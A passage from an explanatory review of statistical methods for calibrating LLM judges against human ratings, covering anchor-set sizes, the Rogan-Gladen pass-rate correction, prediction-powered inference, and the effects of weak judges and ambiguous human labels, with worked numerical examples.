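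Fine-tuning the judge with human ratings did slightly better on distance, at 0.338, but it trained 10.1 million parameters instead of 115,000. Steering requires access to the model's activations, which rules out commercial models available only through an API. It also needs many ratings. The training set was typically 60% of each dataset, and Lyu and colleagues report mixed results with small training sets. All four judges were older models with at most 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much a stronger judge would gain.

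### How many anchors are enough

The number of anchors needed depends on the type of correction the formula makes, and a constant correction needs the fewest. If the differences between judge scores and human ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, 25 anchors are enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.4 points with 95% confidence, and 100 anchors are enough to estimate it to within about 0.2.

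Fitting a line also requires estimating its slope, which is harder when the judge is weak. With a true correlation of 0.3 and eight anchors, the fitted line has a negative slope about a quarter of the time, so calibration would reverse the ranking. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* fitted a separate line for each rubric and redrew the anchors 500 times. With fewer than roughly 40 anchors, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

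Returns diminish quickly above about 100 anchors. Subasic and colleagues found that stopping after 100 ratings gave results about 9% worse than the best point in each run, and stopping after 200 gave results 5% to 6% worse. These figures somewhat overstate the loss, because nobody could know the best point in advance. Among methods fitted once, using all available ratings instead of a tenth of them reduced the error by only 4.3%. For a single criterion, 100 anchors are therefore a sensible starting point, and collecting more makes sense mainly when the calibrated scores still show a clear pattern of errors.

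The rated texts can also be put in the judge's prompt as examples, but the evidence for this is mixed. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* found that it worked better than fitting a line to the same texts. Maia Polo and colleagues found only slight gains from up to 80 examples, much smaller than Bridge's, but they tested only one judge, GPT-4o-mini, on one random split of the data.

### When the prompt or the texts change

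The worked example assumed that a new prompt raises every score by the same amount, but actual changes are less regular. When Li and colleagues removed the list of valid scores from their prompt, about 30% of scores changed by one point. For 56 of 495 summaries, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score matched the human score under only one of the two prompts. They regard this as a sign of stability, since the other 89% matched under both prompts or neither. It is still a problem for calibration, because a constant correction can't undo changes that affect only some texts.

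The solution is to run the judge on the anchor set again and refit the formula. The human ratings are still valid as long as the criterion is the same, so a new prompt or a provider's model update requires only about a hundred judge calls. Anyone who calibrates a judge should therefore keep the anchor texts and their ratings as well as the formula.

Calibration is harder for new kinds of text because the old human ratings may no longer apply. Züfle and colleagues applied the formulas fitted on conversations between strangers to 200 calls about booking or changing flights, most of them with AI agents. When the formulas matched mean and spread, the average gap between judges' scores for overall success fell from 1.44 to 0.29. The researchers conclude that the calibration transfers.

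But this test compares the judges only with one another, so converting every score to the same number would reduce the distance to zero. When the judges chose which of two calls handled the task better, the best judge was right 64.7% of the time. Always choosing the shorter call was right 65.0% of the time, and individual people agreed with the other raters 84.2% of the time. The judges' scores had become comparable with each other, but they were still not good measures of the calls. Testing whether they match human scores would require new human ratings of the calls themselves, which could also serve as a new anchor set.

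## Correcting an average score and stating its uncertainty

Most people who use a judge want one number for a whole system, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that are acceptable. They can correct this number without knowing which individual verdicts are wrong, as long as they know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. They can estimate those error rates from a modest number of human labels.

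### Two prompts, one pass rate

Detailed prompts tend to make judges stricter. Suppose a judge passes 80% of a chatbot's replies with a lenient prompt and 71.5% of the same replies with a strict one. At least one of these figures is wrong.

Let θ be the true share of good replies, t the judge's true-pass rate and f its true-fail rate. The judge passes a share t of the good replies and, by mistake, a share 1 − f of the bad ones. The pass rate it reports is therefore

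p = θt + (1 − θ)(1 − f),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + f − 1)/(t + f − 1).

If human labels show that the lenient prompt has a true-pass rate of 0.95 and a true-fail rate of 0.70, the corrected pass rate is 0.50/0.65, or 76.9%. If both rates are 0.90 for the strict prompt, its corrected pass rate is 0.615/0.80, also 76.9%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

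A lenient judge can overstate or understate the pass rate. With the lenient prompt above, the reported rate is too high when fewer than 86% of the replies are good and too low when more are. If 95% are good, the reported rate is only 92%, because the judge wrongly fails more good replies than the few bad ones it wrongly passes.

Judge errors also shrink the reported differences between systems. If the judge has the same error rates on two systems, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by t + f − 1. A true gap of 10 points is reported as 6.5 points with the lenient prompt and 8 with the strict one.

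### Two sources of uncertainty

The corrected rate is uncertain for two reasons: the judge saw only a sample of the system's replies, and people labelled only some of them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes both. If the judge scores n replies, and its error rates come from g good and b bad replies that people have labelled, then

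variance = [p(1 − p)/n + θ²t(1 − t)/g + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/b]/(t + f − 1)².

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side. (Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary wrong one to each labelled group, which makes the interval more reliable when the groups are small.)

Suppose the judge with the lenient prompt scores 1,000 replies and people label another 200, of which 154 are good and 46 bad. The corrected rate is then 77%, plus or minus 7.3 points. Someone who ignored the judge's errors would report 80%, plus or minus 2.5 points, an interval that misses the true rate. Even if the judge scored an unlimited number of replies, the margin on the corrected rate would only fall to 6.2 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels.

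Lee and colleagues therefore suggest using a small pilot sample to choose how many good and bad replies to label. In this example, their rule gives 124 good and 76 bad replies, which cuts the margin from 7.3 to 7.0 points. The gain is small, and the split is hard to reach because nobody knows which replies are good until people label them. Using the judge's verdicts to pick replies instead would distort the measured error rates.

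### When the judge is worth using

Estimating the pass rate from the 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 5.8 points, which is smaller than the corrected judge's margin. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected estimate is more precise than one from human labels alone, assuming that the judge can score an unlimited number of texts. If the judge's true-pass and true-fail rates are equal, both must be above about 85%. The threshold is higher if nearly all the texts are good or nearly all are bad.

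None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. GPT-4.1 mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

Correcting win rates can make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six older chatbots 100 times, using a different random 10% of the human labels for each correction. Gemini 3 Flash's raw verdicts never produced the right order, while its corrected win rates did so 37 times. But GPT-4.1's raw verdicts produced the right order 86 times and its corrected win rates only 46 times, because estimating the error rates from so few labels added noise. With 40% of the labels, the corrected win rates were right 75 times and the raw verdicts 61 times.

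### Prediction-powered inference

The formula uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. If people labelled a random sample of the system's replies, the labels also show directly that about 77% are good, and the formula ignores this. Prediction-powered inference uses that information:

estimate = judge's mean on the unlabelled texts + average of (human score − judge score) on the labelled texts.

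If the judge's mean score is 80% and its scores on the labelled texts average 3 points higher than people's, the corrected estimate is 77%. The method needs no error rates and works on any scale.

A refined version adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = human mean on the labelled texts + λ × (judge's mean on the unlabelled texts − judge's mean on the labelled texts).

If the judge scores the unlabelled texts higher than the labelled ones, the labelled sample is probably slightly worse than average, so the formula raises the human mean. The software chooses λ to minimize the estimate's variance. If the judge's scores don't help predict the human scores, λ is near 0 and the estimate is close to the human mean. The table compares the methods' margins of error for the example with 1,000 unlabelled and 200 labelled replies.

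| | Lenient prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-rate correction | ±7.3 points | ±6.3 points |
| Human labels alone | ±5.8 points | ±5.8 points |
| Prediction-powered, basic | ±5.2 points | ±5.1 points |
| Prediction-powered, adjusted | ±4.6 points | ±4.3 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples, even the basic version has a smaller variance than the pass-rate correction unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini as judges and 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with the pass-rate correction, which leaves the win rate almost unknown, and 27 to 30 points wide with the adjusted version.

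Ten percent of the votes was only 41 to 49 labels per comparison. An ordinary interval from those labels alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing in this test. In theory, the adjusted version can't do worse than human labels alone, but that guarantee holds only for large samples. These judges were also weak. For Claude against Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.2 had a true-pass rate of 0.64 and a true-fail rate of 0.50.

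In simulations with graded scores, Chen and colleagues got narrower intervals when the software first mapped the judge's scores onto the human scale with a flexible curve.

### A judge that rewards length

Prediction-powered inference can correct a bias that nobody has noticed. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a software package that applies the method to common statistical tests. In its simulated example, a student building an app for practising job interviews adds style rules to make the app's written feedback plainer. A judge gives a score out of 25 to the feedback on each of 60 practice sessions, with and without the rules.

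This judge gives longer texts higher scores, and the rules make the feedback shorter, so the judge's scores can hide a gain. On average they are 0.08 points lower with the rules, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98, so the rules seem to make no difference. To correct for this, the student scores both versions of the feedback for 15 randomly chosen sessions, without knowing which version is which. The corrected estimate is a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32, and the true gain in the simulation was 1.5.

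Checking the judge's overall agreement with the student would not have revealed the problem, because the intraclass correlation was 0.83, which most researchers would consider very good. A bias of a point or two on a 25-point scale barely lowers agreement when scores vary much more than that from text to text, but it can hide the whole difference between two versions.

In Arawjo's simulations with five-point scores, uncorrected judges produced false findings most often when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. One likely reason is that even a small bias looks statistically significant when a judge has little random error.

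Arawjo also gives an example with real data, using 860 essays that students learning English wrote on four topics. Trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). The average score of six model judges had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the raters on a labelled sample, but the judges' scores differed highly significantly between topics in an ordinary test (p = 0.0002). After correction with 30 human-rated essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

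Testing only the human-rated essays would have avoided the mistake just as well. In 300 repetitions with different random samples, both approaches produced a false finding 3.7% of the time. Including the judge's scores is useful because it gives a more precise estimate from the same number of human ratings.

### How many labels a judge saves

If people label m of N texts, and the judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with theirs, the labels are worth about

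m/[1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)]

labels without a judge. For the essays, ρ² was 0.42, so 30 ratings per topic were worth 47. A correlation of 0.5, roughly what G-Eval reached on SummEval with GPT-4, would increase the value of the labels by at most a third. Arawjo recommends using a judge when ρ² is at least 0.4 and considers it not worth the trouble below 0.2.

Two systems can be compared by the difference between their scores on each input. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that the share of human labels a judge saves is about the square of the correlation between its score differences and those from human raters. A judge that scores both systems half a point too high saves just as many labels, because the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. On six sets of machine translations, giving both systems the same inputs generally required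 fewer labels than giving them different ones.

### Choosing which texts to label

Prediction-powered inference depends on people labelling a random sample of replies. If they label mostly short replies, a judge that favours long ones will look less biased than it is. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per system, and evalstats does not report corrected results with fewer than 15. When two systems answer the same questions, people should label both answers to each sampled question.

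The labels used to correct the score should not also be used to improve the judge's prompt. If the prompt is written to fix the judge's mistakes on those texts, the judge will make fewer mistakes there than elsewhere, and the correction will be too small. Perfect agreement between the judge and the labels on a small sample is also risky, because the method then treats the judge as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary texts per system, one that the judge scores slightly too high and one slightly too low.

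The number of labels should not depend on the results either, because an ordinary interval is unreliable if a team keeps labelling until the difference becomes significant. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers intervals that remain valid when people stop labelling early and when the judge's scores guide which texts they check. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) does something similar for rankings in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next.

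### Labels from a different set of texts

Teams often want to reuse old labels. They can do so with the pass-rate correction if the judge's true-pass and true-fail rates are the same on the old and new texts, even if the share of good texts has changed. Those conditions are not enough for reusing old labels with prediction-powered inference.

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good texts and fails 70% of bad ones. Only 25% of the old texts are good, but the judge passes 45% of them, so its pass rate there is 20 points too high. Half of the new texts are good, and the judge passes 60%. Subtracting 20 points gives 40%, which is 10 points too low, while the pass-rate correction gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 50%, the correct share. Lee and colleagues prefer the pass-rate correction for this reason, despite its wider intervals.

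However, the assumption that error rates stay constant is often wrong. Judges can be more likely to accept failed work from a more capable agent, as Li found with coding agents. Suppose a chatbot's new version still gives 77% good replies, but its mistakes are more convincing, so the lenient prompt's true-fail rate falls from 0.70 to 0.60. The judge then passes 82% of replies. Correcting with the old error rates gives 80%, so the chatbot appears to have improved when it hasn't.

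*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found much larger errors with real data. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions whose correct answers were known. The table shows estimates of Gemma's lead in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
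| Pass-rate correction, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Pass-rate correction, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered, adjusted | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the correction with shared error rates made a wrong result much worse. The judge's t + f − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09, close to guessing, for Gemma's. The correction used 0.38 for both, which turned a raw gap of −12.7 into about −33. Prediction-powered inference used separate labels for each model and got the direction right, but its interval still missed the true lead. The miss may be partly chance, because with a judge this weak the estimate depends mostly on the labelled sample.

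Fiedler recommends reporting t + f − 1 for each system, with a confidence interval, before correcting any scores. A large difference in this value between systems rules out shared error rates, but a small difference doesn't prove that it is safe to use the same rates for both. In maths, the interval for the difference included zero, yet correcting with shared rates still gave Qwen a clear lead that didn't exist.

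### Judges close to chance

The pass-rate correction becomes unstable as t + f − 1 approaches zero. If a judge is right 60% of the time on both good and bad texts, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of 2 points in the observed pass rate becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected rate. The formula can also give impossible results. If this judge happens to pass only 30% of a small sample, the corrected rate is −50%, which Lee and colleagues' software would report as 0. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with such a judge, the correction's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from adjusted prediction-powered inference.

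Strong models can also be fairly weak at predicting people's preferences. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. If the model were equally accurate whichever answer people preferred, the correction would multiply errors in the observed win rate by 2.7.

### When the human labels are in doubt

All these methods estimate how the human raters would have labeled every text. If raters mislabel 5% of good replies and 5% of bad ones, a system with 77% good replies gets a corrected rate of about 74%, no matter how many labels the raters provide. Averaging several raters' scores can reduce careless mistakes, but it doesn't help when a text has more than one reasonable label.

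Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that texts with more than one reasonable rating are common, and that forcing raters to choose one answer hides them. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies are clearly toxic and another 20% could reasonably count as toxic or not. Raters who must answer yes or no would put the toxicity rate at 10% if they always answered no in unclear cases, and at 30% if they always answered yes. A correction based on their ratings would reproduce either figure with a narrow interval, although the difference comes only from how raters handle unclear cases.

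Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity. When they selected a judge the usual way, by comparing its ratings with single human labels, it performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for several reasonable answers. They conclude that relying on single labels also calls prediction-powered estimates into question. The arithmetic is still sound, but the figure they correct towards may not be the one the user wants. Letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option, would at least show how many texts are in dispute.
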